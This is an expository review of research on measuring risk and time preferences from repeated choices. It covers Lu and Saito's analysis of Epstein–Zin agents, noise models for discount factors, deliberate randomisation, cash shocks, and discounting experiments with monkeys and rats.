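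The agent's choice changes once the future is worth more than an extra 12.5 cents today. At exactly 12.5 cents the two options tie, since √3.125 equals the average of √10.125 and √0.125. If the menu returns only every n days, with no consumption in between, the value of its next appearance is multiplied by 0.9^n. At n = 30 the future is worth just over 12.5 cents, so the agent still turns down the $3. The agent takes the $3 only when the menu returns every 31 days or more.

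A static analyst who watches the daily choices sees the agent flip every time and concludes that its RRA is below 0.42, when it is really 0.5. That error is small only because a single offer gives the analyst just an upper bound. Suppose the analyst raises the sure amount until the agent stops flipping. In a one-off choice the agent would switch at $2.50, but in the daily menu it keeps flipping until the sure amount reaches $4.87. From that switching point, the static analyst would infer an RRA of about 0.04.

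Swapping the parameters produces the opposite error. An agent with RRA = 0 and ψ = 0.5 doesn't mind risk but wants steady consumption. In a one-off choice it takes the flip, because the flip pays $5 on average, which is more than $3. When the menu returns every day, it takes the $3, because always flipping is only as good to it as a sure $2.74 a day, and flipping once and then taking $3 a day is only as good as a sure $2.97. The static analyst wrongly concludes that the agent is risk-averse.

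| RRA | ψ | Sure amount at which the agent switches, one-off | Sure amount at which it switches, daily | RRA that a static analyst infers from the daily menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $2.50 | $4.87 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | $5.00 | $2.74 | 0.46 |

The inferred figures in the last column are close to ψ and far from RRA, unless ψ and RRA coincide. For a patient agent, one day's outcome is such a small part of the total that aversion to risk in the total hardly affects the choice. The choice depends mostly on the agent's wish to avoid a mixture of $10 days and $0 days. The static analyst, who is trying to measure risk aversion, therefore mostly measures the desire for smooth consumption, and the inferred figure converges to ψ as δ approaches 1.

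### Why the direction is predictable

Lu and Saito prove that the pattern holds for any daily menu that includes a sure amount. Their first proposition shows that if ψ is at or below RRA in every mood, the share of choices that go to the sure amount rises as the menu returns less often, provided the agent consumes nothing in between. If ψ is at or above RRA in every mood, that share falls.

The proof compares how the agent sees today's consumption under two continuation values, a high one v₁ and a low one v₂. Write σ for (1 − ψ)/(1 − RRA). A little algebra gives

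$$\varphi(c,v_1)=\Big[\varphi(c,v_2)^{\sigma}+\delta\,(v_1^{\sigma}-v_2^{\sigma})\Big]^{1/\sigma}$$

So the agent's utility under the better future is a transformation of its utility under the worse one, of the form (x^σ + k)^(1/σ) with k positive. When ψ is below RRA, σ is above 1 and the transformation is convex. For the agent with the square-root aggregator, σ is 2 and the transformation is √(x² + k), which is flat near zero and then rises. A convex transformation makes a utility function less risk-averse, so the agent accepts every gamble under the better future that it would accept under the worse one, and perhaps others. Delaying the menu's return, with nothing in between, makes the future worse and so makes the agent more cautious. When ψ is above RRA, σ is below 1 and the transformation is concave, so a better future makes the agent more cautious and a delay makes it less cautious.

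The second proposition follows from letting the delay grow without limit. The continuation value shrinks to zero, and the aggregator becomes a constant times c^(1−RRA), the utility function that a static analyst assumes. When ψ is below RRA, the sure amount's share rises as the delay grows, so its share when the menu returns daily must be lower than RRA alone would predict. The static analyst attributes this low share to low risk aversion and so underestimates RRA. When ψ is above RRA, the static analyst overestimates it. In a 2019 draft, Lu and Saito state the same result in terms of timing. The analyst underestimates risk aversion for agents who prefer early resolution and overestimates it for those who prefer late resolution. Lu and colleagues find biases in the same directions when they simulate a small engine-replacement problem, and their estimates for Harold Zuercher suggest a preference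 for late resolution.

Lu and Saito also explain the result by two opposing effects of frequent flipping. An agent whose flip goes badly today can hope for better luck tomorrow, which makes frequent flipping more attractive, but frequent flipping also makes consumption vary more from one period to the next. The first effect is stronger when ψ is below RRA. They suggest that a shopper who visits the grocery store every day may try riskier brands than one who rarely goes. They also mention Paul Samuelson's 1963 discussion of people who refuse a bet once but would accept a long series of the same bet. Samuelson called this a fallacy, but it can be consistent for an agent with ψ below RRA.

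The result also depends on how good the common future is, so describing it in terms of frequency is a bit misleading. Lu and Saito note in a footnote that the effect of delay reverses if the agent receives the highest possible consumption between menus instead of nothing. For example, if the analyst offers the agent with ψ = 0 and RRA = 0.5 a choice between $4.90 and the flip every day, it takes the $4.90, which is just above its switching point of $4.87. If the offer instead comes every second day and the agent receives $10 on the days between, its future is richer and its switching point rises to about $4.91. It then chooses the flip, taking more risk even though the menu returns less often.

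This also casts doubt on the benchmark. In these propositions, the one-off choice that reveals RRA is followed by no further consumption, which isn't true for anyone in an experiment. With an income of just two cents a day from tomorrow on, the same agent would prefer the flip to the $3 in a one-off choice. So if people treat their experimental winnings as part of their overall consumption, a genuine one-off choice won't measure their RRA either. The analyst's mistake is to ignore the agent's future, which may include more than the return of the menu.

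The error can also bias estimates of things other than preferences, such as repair costs. Lu and Saito consider phone owners who decide each year whether to buy insurance, when each owner knows what a repair would cost and the analyst doesn't. Suppose the insurance costs $50 and one phone in four breaks. A risk-neutral owner with standard utility buys if the repair would cost at least $200, so an analyst who assumes standard utility takes the share of owners who buy as the share whose repairs would cost at least that much. But risk-neutral owners with a positive ψ will buy at somewhat lower repair costs, because a large bill this year would make their consumption uneven. The analyst therefore overestimates repair costs.

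### How large the error can be

To test whether the bias matters in practice, Lu and Saito simulate an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 whose moods vary. Each day it draws ψ uniformly from 0 to 0.5 and, independently, RRA uniformly from 0.5 to 0.97. Since RRA is always above 0.42, this agent would take the $3 in every one-off choice. Each day's draw is independent of the last, so the value of facing the menu tomorrow is the same in every mood, and Lu and Saito can solve the Bellman equation for a single number. When the menu returns daily, the agent takes the $3 less than 20% of the time.

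They then vary the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Share of days on which the agent takes the $3 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 24.8% |
| 0.80 | 20.9% |
| 0.90 | 17.8% |
| 0.99 | 15.6% |

Under standard utility this column would read 100% throughout.

The figures make sense if daily choices mostly reflect ψ. An agent whose choices depended only on ψ would take the $3 whenever ψ was above 0.42, which happens about 15% of the time when ψ is drawn from 0 to 0.5. The simulated share falls towards 15% as the agent becomes more patient. The same reasoning works when Lu and Saito stop drawing the two parameters independently and instead draw them uniformly from all pairs in which ψ is below RRA and RRA is at most 0.97. This agent takes the $3 in 80% of one-off choices but in at most 32% of repeated ones, and ψ is above 0.42 in 32% of such pairs.

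The size of the bias depends heavily on the assumed distribution of ψ. With four different beta distributions, the share of $3 choices is 0.5%, 8.9%, 27.0% and 47.6%, and with a binomial distribution it is close to zero. In all these cases, the agent would always take the $3 in a one-off choice. The bias is therefore large in every case, but the range is too wide to quote a typical value. The reported figure has also changed between drafts. In January 2020, Lu and Saito wrote in one place that the agent would choose the flip more than 50% of the time and in another that it would do so more than 95% of the time. The abstract of the forthcoming version mentions neither the bias nor Epstein–Zin preferences.

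An analyst who ignores the repetition will underestimate this agent's risk aversion, perhaps badly, but has no grounds for calling it risk-loving. Lu and Saito go too far when they say the analyst would take the agent for "mostly risk-loving". The flip pays $5 on average, so anyone with an RRA below 0.42 prefers it to $3, including many people who are mildly risk-averse. To find out whether the agent loves risk, the analyst would have to offer it at least $5 for sure instead of the flip, and the simulated agent would take the sure amount. When ψ is between 0 and RRA, the aggregator is concave in today's consumption whatever the continuation value, so the agent never prefers a gamble to its average.

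The gap between ψ and RRA may never be as wide as in these examples. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, connect the gap to a property they call stochastic impatience. If a coin flip decides between a large prize and a small one, and one of the prizes comes early and the other late, a stochastically impatient agent wants the large prize to be the early one. They show that, in a broad class of models, agents have this property only if RRA and ψ are close enough, and that all the commonly used parameters for Epstein–Zin preferences violate it. Anyone who finds the property compelling should therefore doubt those parameters, and with them the largest biases. But RRA and ψ can be close enough to satisfy the property and still differ enough to cause serious errors. The agent with ψ = 0 and RRA = 0.5 prefers a coin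 flip between $10 today and $3 tomorrow to one between $3 today and $10 tomorrow, and a static analyst would still put its RRA at 0.04.

### When the analyst can ignore the future

The analyst can use the replacement test described earlier to check whether the common future matters without first estimating the agent's parameters. Lu and Saito call the condition behind the test independence of continuation menus. It holds if choice frequencies never change when the analyst replaces the future that all options share, whether that future is a single menu or a lottery over menus. Lu and Saito's second theorem states that only agents with standard utility satisfy this condition.

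The proof works because, under the condition, the agent also can't care how today's luck is correlated with tomorrow's. Suppose one coin decides both whether the agent gets $10 today and whether it keeps the daily offer from tomorrow on. In the first version, heads brings both and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings the $10 but ends the offer, while tails pays nothing but keeps the offer. Either way the agent has a 50% chance of $10 today and a 50% chance of keeping the offer, so independence of continuation menus requires it to be indifferent. But the agent with ψ = 0 and RRA = 0.5 values the first version at 1.16 and the second at 1.55, because it prefers good luck on one to make up for bad luck on the other. If an agent is indifferent between all such pairings, today's utility and the value of the future must enter as a sum.

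An agent that adds today's utility to a term for the future may still not have standard utility, because that term could be a curved function of the continuation value. The curve doesn't matter in a daily menu, but it does when the agent learns today about money it will receive tomorrow. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure $3 tomorrow and a coin flip today that pays tomorrow. The curved function applies to the combined value of tomorrow's money and everything after it, so the value of the later future affects how much the agent minds the risk. The test therefore has to cover common futures that begin two days ahead as well as those that begin one day ahead.

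For Epstein–Zin agents, it is also enough to check that the agent doesn't care when uncertainty ends, because indifference to timing means that ψ equals RRA. The earlier exception, an agent whose discount factor depends on today's consumption, has what economists call Uzawa–Epstein utility. Lu and Saito show that timing indifference characterises exactly this class:

$$\varphi(c,v)=\big(1-\delta(c)\big)\,w(c)+\delta(c)\,v$$

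This is linear in v, so the agent has no reason to want news about the future early or late.

For example, suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 on days when it wins nothing and 0.8 on days when it wins either $3 or $10. Let w be 0 for nothing, 0.548 for $3 and 1 for $10. The options are then worth

$$\text{\$3: }\;0.110+0.8\,v\qquad\qquad\text{flip: }\;0.100+0.85\,v$$

If nothing follows, v is zero and the agent takes the $3. If the menu returns daily, the agent flips, because always flipping is worth 0.667 and taking the $3 for one day instead is worth 0.643. A static analyst misjudges this agent even though it passes every test of timing. Flipping has an added appeal unrelated to risk, because on the days when the agent loses, it stays patient and gives more weight to the future.

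The missing condition is repeated independence, a version of the independence axiom. In ordinary expected-utility theory, that axiom says that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which of the two a person prefers. Suppose the analyst mixes both the $3 and the flip, half and half, with a sure $4. The agent then chooses between an even chance of $3 or $4 and a lottery that pays $4 half the time, $10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Because the menu repeats, tomorrow's menu contains the mixed options too. Repeated independence requires the choice frequencies to be the same as before the mixing. Lu and Saito's third theorem is that timing indifference and repeated independence together are equivalent to independence of continuation menus, and so to standard utility.

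The agent with the variable discount factor fails this test. If the analyst adds an 80% chance each day that the chosen option pays nothing, tomorrow's menu is worth much less to the agent, v falls to about 0.18, and the agent goes back to the $3. The agent switches because mixing every option every day changes the future as well as the present, but an economist who knew only the textbook axiom might conclude that the agent violates expected utility. Lu and Saito call such violations spurious when they find them in Epstein–Zin agents, because the agent is still maximising expected utility over today's consumption and tomorrow's menu taken together.

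For Epstein–Zin agents, the direction of the violation again depends on the parameters. When ψ is below RRA, mixing both options with something worse makes the agent choose the sure amount more often. The analyst can use this effect, because as the daily chance that the choice counts shrinks towards zero, so does the continuation value, and the choice frequencies approach those that RRA alone would produce. But that chance may have to be very small. The agent with ψ = 0 and RRA = 0.5 keeps choosing the flip until the chance falls to about 1.4%. The method also works only if the agent has no other income.

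Lu and Saito conclude that any departure from standard utility obliges the analyst to take repetition into account. They prove only that for every such agent there is some repeated menu in which the common future matters, and that may not be the menu the analyst is using. For example, an agent that adds a curved function of the continuation value gives perfectly reliable answers in daily menus. A menu can also show no effect even when the effect is large. The agent with ψ = 0 and RRA = 0.5 prefers the flip to $3 whether it expects $1 a day or $10 a day afterwards, so an analyst who swapped one future for the other would see no change. If the sure amount is $4.90, the same agent takes the sure money when $1 a day follows and the flip when $10 a day follows. A useful test therefore needs options between which the agent is nearly indifferent.

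## Why the same agent chooses differently each time

Lu and Saito attribute variation in choices to a hidden state that changes what the agent wants. But an agent whose tastes never change can also choose differently from day to day. It may compare the options imprecisely, vary its choices on purpose, or be short of cash on some days. The discount factor an analyst infers from choice frequencies depends on which explanation they assume.

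### One frequency, two discount factors

Much empirical work assumes fixed tastes and adds a random shock to each option's value, as in the logit rule. Suppose the agent chooses between $7 tomorrow and $10 the day after, and values money in proportion to its amount. The $7 is worth 7δ and the $10 is worth 10δ². With logit shocks of the standard size, the chance that the agent waits for the $10 is

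$$P(\text{wait})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(10\delta^2-7\delta)}}$$

The chance that the agent waits is 86% at δ = 0.9, 50% at δ = 0.7 and 35% at δ = 0.6. It reaches a minimum of 23% at δ = 0.35 and then rises, even though the agent is becoming less patient. At δ = 0.1 it is 35% again, so an analyst who sees the agent wait 35% of the time can't tell whether δ is 0.6 or 0.1.

The chance rises because a very impatient agent finds both future rewards almost worthless. The difference between them shrinks towards zero while the shocks stay the same size, so the choice approaches a coin toss. Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model uses the same effect to measure δ.

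In *Discrete Choice Estimation of Time Preferences*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2014) prove that, with exponential or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the problem affects every pair of payments in which the earlier one is still in the future. The problem also limits how impatient an agent can appear. If the agent always took the $7, the best-fitting δ would be 0.35, even if the agent cared nothing about the future.

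The problem disappears when the earlier payment is immediate, because $7 today is worth 7 whatever δ is. A choice between $7 today and $10 tomorrow would therefore distinguish a δ of 0.6 from a δ of 0.1, since the agent would wait 27% of the time with the first value and almost never with the second.

### Changing where the randomness enters

An alternative model multiplies each option's value by a random shock instead of adding a shock to it. The odds of waiting then equal the ratio of the two values, 10δ² to 7δ, so they always fall as the agent becomes less patient.

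Apesteguia and Ballester remedy this by dropping the shocks and making the discount factor random. For each choice, the agent draws a δ, applies it to every future day and takes the option that is better under that δ. In the example, it waits when δ is above 0.7. Every pair of payments like this one has a single cutoff, so making the agent less patient on average can never make it wait more often.

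The table compares the three approaches. In the last column, the draws are spread evenly from 0.1 below the average to 0.1 above it.

| Discount factor (fixed or average) | Chance of waiting, additive noise | Multiplicative noise | Random discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 35% | 46% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 23% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 13% | 0% |

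If the agent waits 35% of the time, the analyst will infer a discount factor of 0.6 or 0.1 if they assume additive noise, 0.38 if they assume multiplicative noise, and an average of 0.67 if they assume the discount factor itself is random. These figures also depend on how much randomness the analyst assumes, which in practice they would have to estimate from other choices.

The type of noise also changes estimates from real data. Pennesi (2021), in *Intertemporal discrete choice*, fitted additive and multiplicative noise to 5,340 choices that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen had collected in Vietnam. The subjects chose between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one three days to three months later. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, additive noise gave a daily δ of 0.99 and a present-bias factor β of 0.644, while multiplicative noise gave 0.98 and 0.529. The small difference in δ compounds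 over time. By Pennesi's estimates, a payment three months away is worth about 31% of an immediate one under additive noise and 16% under multiplicative noise. The two models fit almost equally well, with an adjusted R² of 0.522 for additive noise and 0.535 for multiplicative.

Apesteguia and Ballester's problem can't explain this gap, because the smaller sum was always immediate. Pennesi suggests that the cause is additive noise, which implies that people choose more randomly between two sums when both are a month away than when both are immediate. If people are equally consistent in both cases, as a crowd with fixed tastes would be, the model can fit their choices only with a δ closer to 1. We can't tell from the Vietnamese data whether this happened, because nobody chose between two sums on the same date. The comparison also isn't quite even, because Pennesi let the size of the additive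 noise vary but fixed the size of the multiplicative noise.

Multiplicative noise also has a drawback for repeated menus. It works well when each option is a single payment, but Pennesi shows that the chance of waiting can again move the wrong way when the options are streams of payments. Because a repeated menu comes back, each of its options is such a stream. Suppose the agent chooses between $7 and $10 today. If nothing follows, the odds are 10 to 7, and it takes the larger payment 59% of the time. If both options also lead to a future worth $50, the odds become 60 to 57, and it takes the larger payment 51% of the time. The common future no longer cancels, even though the agent has standard utility.

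### When attitudes to risk vary as well

A discount factor alone doesn't determine how patiently an agent behaves. *Random Discounted Expected Utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2024) compares two agents, each with a background wealth of 100. One has r = 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.91, and takes 71.5 now over 80 one period later. The other has r = 0 and a discount factor of 0.90, and waits for the 80. The agent with the higher r gains less from the extra money, so it appears less patient even though its discount factor is slightly higher.

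In the model, the agent draws both r and a discount rate from a joint distribution on each occasion, then maximises discounted expected utility. The paper proves that raising the average discount rate shifts choices towards earlier payments, and that raising the average r shifts them towards both safer gambles and earlier payments.

The random-parameter model was tested on 202 people from a Danish experiment, who each faced up to 36 choices between gambles and 54 between payments at different dates. For the whole population, the average r and discount rate were similar to those from two models with fixed tastes, one with additive and one with multiplicative noise. For individuals, the fixed-taste models often gave absurd values, mostly for people who never switched options in at least one list of choices. These people made up almost half the sample. The random-parameter estimates stayed close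 to figures calculated directly from each person's switching points. That benchmark somewhat favors the model, since it also treats each switching point as a draw from the person's changing tastes.

Assuming additive noise made people look more patient in Vietnam, but it can also make them look less patient. When Apesteguia and colleagues analysed a different experiment, in which 80 people divided money between two dates, the model with additive noise gave an annual discount rate nearly twice as high as the 34% from the model with random parameters. An analyst therefore can't correct for the wrong noise model by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

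### Switching on purpose

All these models treat inconsistency as involuntary. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested whether people switch deliberately. They asked 80 students to choose between pairs of gambles and paid them for one randomly selected round. When the repeats of a question were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. The students then answered questions three times in a row, knowing in advance that the questions would repeat. Their tastes had almost no time to change, yet 71% gave different answers to at least one question, almost always when neither gamble was clearly better.

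On the difficult questions, the median student spent seven seconds on the first answer and two on each repeat, which suggests they had already made a plan. Of those who switched, 79% said they did so on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify. Some questions also let students pay a small fee to have a coin flip choose between the two gambles, and 29% of the students paid it at least once.

A shorter experiment found the same behaviour in choices over time. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 47 students three times in a row whether they wanted $12 today and $10 in two weeks, or $3 today and $22 in two weeks, and 34% gave different answers. Those students' discount factors probably hadn't changed within minutes. But Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they can't rule out a fresh random shock to each answer.

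If people switch on purpose, a frequency of 35% is a mixture they have chosen, and it doesn't mean that waiting was the better option 35% of the time. Suppose an agent always has a δ of 0.6, so that the $7 tomorrow is worth 4.2 and the $10 the day after is worth 3.6. It picks the share p of occasions on which it waits to maximise

$$3.6\,p+4.2\,(1-p)-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The terms with logarithms represent a taste for mixing and are largest at p = ½. The best p has log odds of −0.6, so the agent waits 35% of the time, as it would under the logit rule. An analyst who wrongly attributed the varying choices to random shocks would still infer the correct difference in value, but one who assumed a random discount factor, with the same spread as in the table, would report an average discount factor of 0.67 and daily variation that doesn't exist.

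Lu and Saito's axioms exclude people who randomize on purpose. An analyst can check for such people by adding a random mix of the two options to the menu, roughly as Agranov and Ortoleva did with their coin flip.

Not everyone who switches does so deliberately. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment with 49 students and tracked their mouse movements, on the theory that the mouse takes a less direct path when a person feels torn. Slightly fewer people switched than in the earlier experiment, 84% when the repeats were far apart and 65% when they came in a row. When the repeats came in a row, the mouse paths became much straighter after the first answer, which again suggests that the students were following a plan.

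Twelve students had switched even on questions where one gamble was plainly better. Their paths wandered more when they switched, and they switched much less once the repeats came in a row. The other 37 switched about equally often in both parts, and when the repeats were far apart, their paths looked the same whether they switched or not. Adamo and Coricelli conclude that the twelve were making errors and that the others were randomising deliberately. The evidence for deliberate randomising is weaker when the repeats were far apart, because a person whose tastes had changed in the meantime wouldn't necessarily feel more torn either. Adamo and Coricelli also fitted two simple models to the choices. Expected utility with errors did better than deliberate coin-flipping, but they consider the comparison inconclusive.

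### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so the time they take can help to reveal how strong the preference is. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, mainly use the drift diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold b in favour of one option. The evidence drifts towards the better option at an average speed v, which depends on the difference in value. If we record each choice as +1 or −1, then

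$$\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}=\frac{v}{b}$$

The choice frequencies in this model follow the logit rule. They are almost the same for a strong preference and a very strong one, because in both cases the person picks the same option nearly every time, but the response times still differ.

Echenique and colleagues applied the method to 100 people who had each made about 141 choices between an immediate sum and $10 later. They fitted the model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The predictions were wrong 6.3% of the time with response times and 7.5% without them. For almost 90% of the people, leaving out response times lowered the estimated discount factor, making them look less patient.

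Echenique and colleagues had to assume a scale for the utility of money to convert their estimates into discount factors. That scale affects the size of the gap but not its direction. The method could still mislead an analyst if people switch their choices on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva's students answered repeated questions in two seconds, and an analyst using the model would interpret that speed as a sign of strong preference.

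### Cash shocks that look like impatience

Even if the analyst models the noise correctly, measured patience may change while δ stays the same. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, argue that choices between dated sums of money show how much a person values cash now relative to cash later, which depends on their finances as well as on δ.

In their example, two people earn 3 in each of two periods, can save or borrow at zero interest, and have logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth 1/c to someone who spends c. The person with δ = 1 spends 3 in each period. The person with δ = ½ spends 4 now and 2 later, so an extra dollar is worth ¼ now and ½ × ½ = ¼ later. Both are therefore indifferent between a small sum now and the same sum later, so an experimenter would measure the same patience in each.

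If people can't save or borrow at all, δ affects their choices again, but so does luck. Suppose a person with δ = 0.9 and the same utility normally spends $3 a week. In a week when they have only $2, an extra dollar is worth 0.5 now and 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3 next week, so they behave as if δ were 0.6. In a week when they have $4, they behave as if δ were 1.2. When choosing between next week and the week after, they would apply 0.9. This person reverses their choices in both directions, just like an agent with random patience, so an analyst can't use those reversals to tell the two apart.

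Dean and Sautmann looked for such effects among 1,013 households in Bamako, Mali. In each of three weeks, the head of each household chose between 300 CFA francs (about $0.60) a week later and various sums immediately. On average, the household heads treated a franc now as worth about 4.7 francs a week later. Interpreting this as a discount factor would give an implausibly low 0.21 per week.

Participants became less patient in weeks with a theft, an illness or damage to property, and more patient in weeks with higher income. The effect was clearest for income that the household had hardly any control over, such as formal transfers. An extra $100 of such income lowered the figure of 4.7 by about 0.4. The median household earned only $31 a week, so cash shocks of ordinary size explain only a small part of the variation. Dean and Sautmann count five other studies that found a link and three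 that didn't, including the work by Meier and Sprenger that Lu and Saito cite.

Cash also differs from a mood in that the agent's choices can affect it. Money the agent takes today is still there tomorrow, so if the stakes are large enough, today's choice changes how patient the agent will appear next time, even if the menu is the same. The payments in Mali were probably too small to have this effect, at about 2% of the median household's weekly income.

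## Whether the agent foresees the repetition

Lu and Saito assume a "fully sophisticated" agent, which knows that it will face the menu again whatever it chooses, and plans for this. A real agent may not know this, or may know it and still decide on each offer separately. In either case, the static analyst gets the right answer, and an analyst who models the repetition makes the opposite of the error that the static analyst makes with a sophisticated agent.

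The opposite error can be much larger. Suppose the agent with ψ = 0 and RRA = 0.5 never looks beyond today. When the coin flip is on offer every day, it switches to the sure money at $2.50, as it would in a one-off choice. An analyst who assumes that this agent plans ahead, with ψ = 0 and δ = 0.9, will infer an RRA of about 6.3, more than twelve times the true value, because an agent that knew it could flip again tomorrow would be this cautious only if it were very risk-averse.

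### Pauses that animals overlook

Psychologists usually measure an animal's patience by offering it a small reward soon or a larger one later, many times in a row. If the next trial began right after the reward, choosing the small one would speed up the session. Experimenters therefore add a pause after each reward, longer after the small one, so that every trial takes the same time. The task is then a repeated menu, but the animal has to learn this for itself.

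Suppose an animal that doesn't discount is trying to earn as much juice as it can from two levers. One gives 2 drops after 1 second, followed by a 5-second pause, and the other gives 3 drops after 4 seconds, followed by a 2-second pause. A trial takes 6 seconds either way, so the animal can earn 20 drops a minute from the first lever or 30 from the second. If it overlooks the pauses, it compares 2 drops per second with 0.75 and always takes the smaller reward. An analyst who looks at each trial in isolation and assumes exponential discounting will infer that 2δ is greater than 3δ⁴, which puts the discount factor δ below 0.874 per second. A reward a minute away would then be worth at most about 0.03% of an immediate one, although the animal actually values the two equally.

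An animal may also notice the pauses but not that their length depends on its choice. If it expects a pause of b seconds after either reward, then its estimate of the reward rate from r drops after D seconds is

$$\frac{r}{D+b}=\frac{1}{b}\cdot\frac{r}{1+D/b}$$

The factor 1/b is the same for both levers, so the animal ranks them exactly as a hyperbolic discounter with a discount rate of 1/b would. If it expects a 1-second pause, it appears to discount a reward by half in the first second. In the example, even knowing the average pause isn't enough to make the animal choose the large reward. The two pauses average 3.5 seconds, and an animal that expects that pause after either reward still prefers the small one, because it expects 0.44 drops per second from the small reward and 0.40 from the large one.

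*The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* notes that maximising the reward rate produces apparently hyperbolic discounting, but that animals in most such experiments earn far less than they could. An animal that misjudges the pauses would both appear to discount hyperbolically and earn far less than it could.

Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013), in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, tested this explanation on monkeys. In their standard task, the delay before the reward and the pause after it added up to 6 seconds, and the pause averaged 3 seconds. They fitted a model in which the monkeys maximise their long-run reward rate but may misjudge the pause, and the fitted pause was shorter than the real one. In another version, the same pause followed both rewards and varied from 0 to 10 seconds. Longer pauses made the monkeys'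 discounting look less steep, but the fitted pause was still too short. The monkeys also became more patient when a small extra reward marked the end of the pause.

In *Explicit Information Reduces Discounting Behavior in Monkeys*, Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010) found that two monkeys discounted less when a cue showed them how long the pause would be. The cue doesn't change the rewards or the delays, so a fixed discount rate alone can't explain its effect.

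*Rationalizing Decision-Making* objects that animals estimate intervals from milliseconds to minutes too accurately for poor timing to be the whole explanation. One possible answer, from *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, is that animals time events precisely while they can still influence the outcome and less precisely during the pause, when they can't. A model built on this idea reproduces the monkeys' underestimates.

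If an animal's choices revealed a stable discount rate, that rate should carry over to other tasks. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four monkeys the standard choice task mixed with a foraging task, in which they decided when to leave a patch of dwindling rewards. The monkeys were more patient in the foraging task. Optimal foraging equations with no adjustable parameters fitted their foraging behaviour well, while the discount rate from the choice task fitted it poorly. Carter and Redish (2016), in *Rats value time differently on equivalent foraging and delay-discounting tasks*, gave rats a foraging task and a delay-discounting task with matching reward rates and physical demands. The rats waited much longer in the foraging task.

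Waiting longer can be poor planning. In *Subjective costs drive overly patient foraging strategies in rats* (2013), rats waited so long for delayed food that they ate less than they would have by skipping it. An analyst who treated foraging as the true measure of patience could therefore overestimate how patient the rats are.

*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that animals really are impatient. Eight rats chose between a small reward after 1 second and a reward of the same size or larger after 1 to 6 seconds. In one version, the pause after the reward was fixed, so waiting lowered the reward rate. In the other, the pause was adjusted to keep trials equally long, so waiting did not lower it. A rat that overlooked the pauses would dislike waiting equally in both versions, while a rat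 that understood them and maximised its reward rate would dislike waiting only in the first. The rats' behaviour was in between, with each extra second of waiting lowering the log odds of choosing the later reward by 0.24 in the first version and by 0.15 in the second.

The same rats also responded correctly to pauses when foraging. They left a patch 1.4 harvests earlier, on average, when the pause after each reward was 12 seconds instead of 3. Kane and colleagues conclude that the rats' impatience is real, because across their experiments a model with separate discount rates for the short and the long term fitted better than models in which the rats misjudge delays. Kane and colleagues accept that an untested kind of mistiming could still explain the results.

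For every form of discounting they tried, a model that counted only the next reward fitted the rats' lever choices worse than one that counted all future rewards, and it made the rats look more impatient. But for six of the eight rats, the next-reward model's parameters predicted foraging better. So the rats probably do discount, though less steeply than the next-reward model implies, and it isn't clear how far ahead they look.

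### Choices considered together

An experimenter can tell people that an offer will be repeated. But people who know this may still decide each case on its own, which economists call narrow bracketing.

In *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-Control*, Kirby and Guastello (2001) gave students a series of five choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Students who chose for the whole series at once were more patient than those who chose one at a time, with both money and pizza.

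Present bias can make an agent choose differently when it decides for a whole series than when it makes a single choice. Suppose β = 0.6, δ = 1, and the agent can have $7 now or $10 in a week. The $10 feels like $6, so it takes the $7. If it must pick one option today for all five such weekly choices, the early payments are worth 7 + 0.6 × 28 = 23.8 and the late ones 0.6 × 50 = 30, so it chooses to wait every time. An agent that discounts exponentially would choose the same way in both cases, because discounting scales both options in each later choice by the same factor.

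However, choosing for all five weeks is a commitment, and an agent can foresee a choice without being able to commit to it. Kirby and Guastello also had some students choose one at a time, but suggested to them that today's choice might indicate what they would choose later. These students were more patient than those who heard no suggestion, but less patient than those who had to commit. An agent that takes its later choices as given would have no reason to respond to the suggestion. The students may have felt that giving in once would make it harder to hold out the next time.

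The classic example for gambles is a bet Samuelson offered some colleagues, a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A series of a hundred bets pays $5,000 on average and loses money about once in 2,300 tries.

Samuelson proved that this is inconsistent if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 bets, he would prefer to skip the last one, however the others had turned out. He would therefore prefer 99 bets to 100, 98 to 99 for the same reason, and so on down to no bets at all.

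The standard model allows the colleague's answer if his attitude to the bet depends on his wealth. Suppose every dollar below his present wealth counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar above it. One bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets leave him $400 up a quarter of the time, $100 up half the time and $200 down a quarter of the time, which is worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so he accepts. Samuelson's proof doesn't apply because this man would accept a single bet if he were already $100 richer.

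This requires the results to accumulate in one total. Suppose instead that he spends each day's winnings the same day, or cuts that day's spending to cover a loss, and judges each day by the same rule. His total under standard utility is then the sum of a hundred values of −25, so he should refuse the series. An Epstein–Zin agent with ψ below RRA can still accept it.

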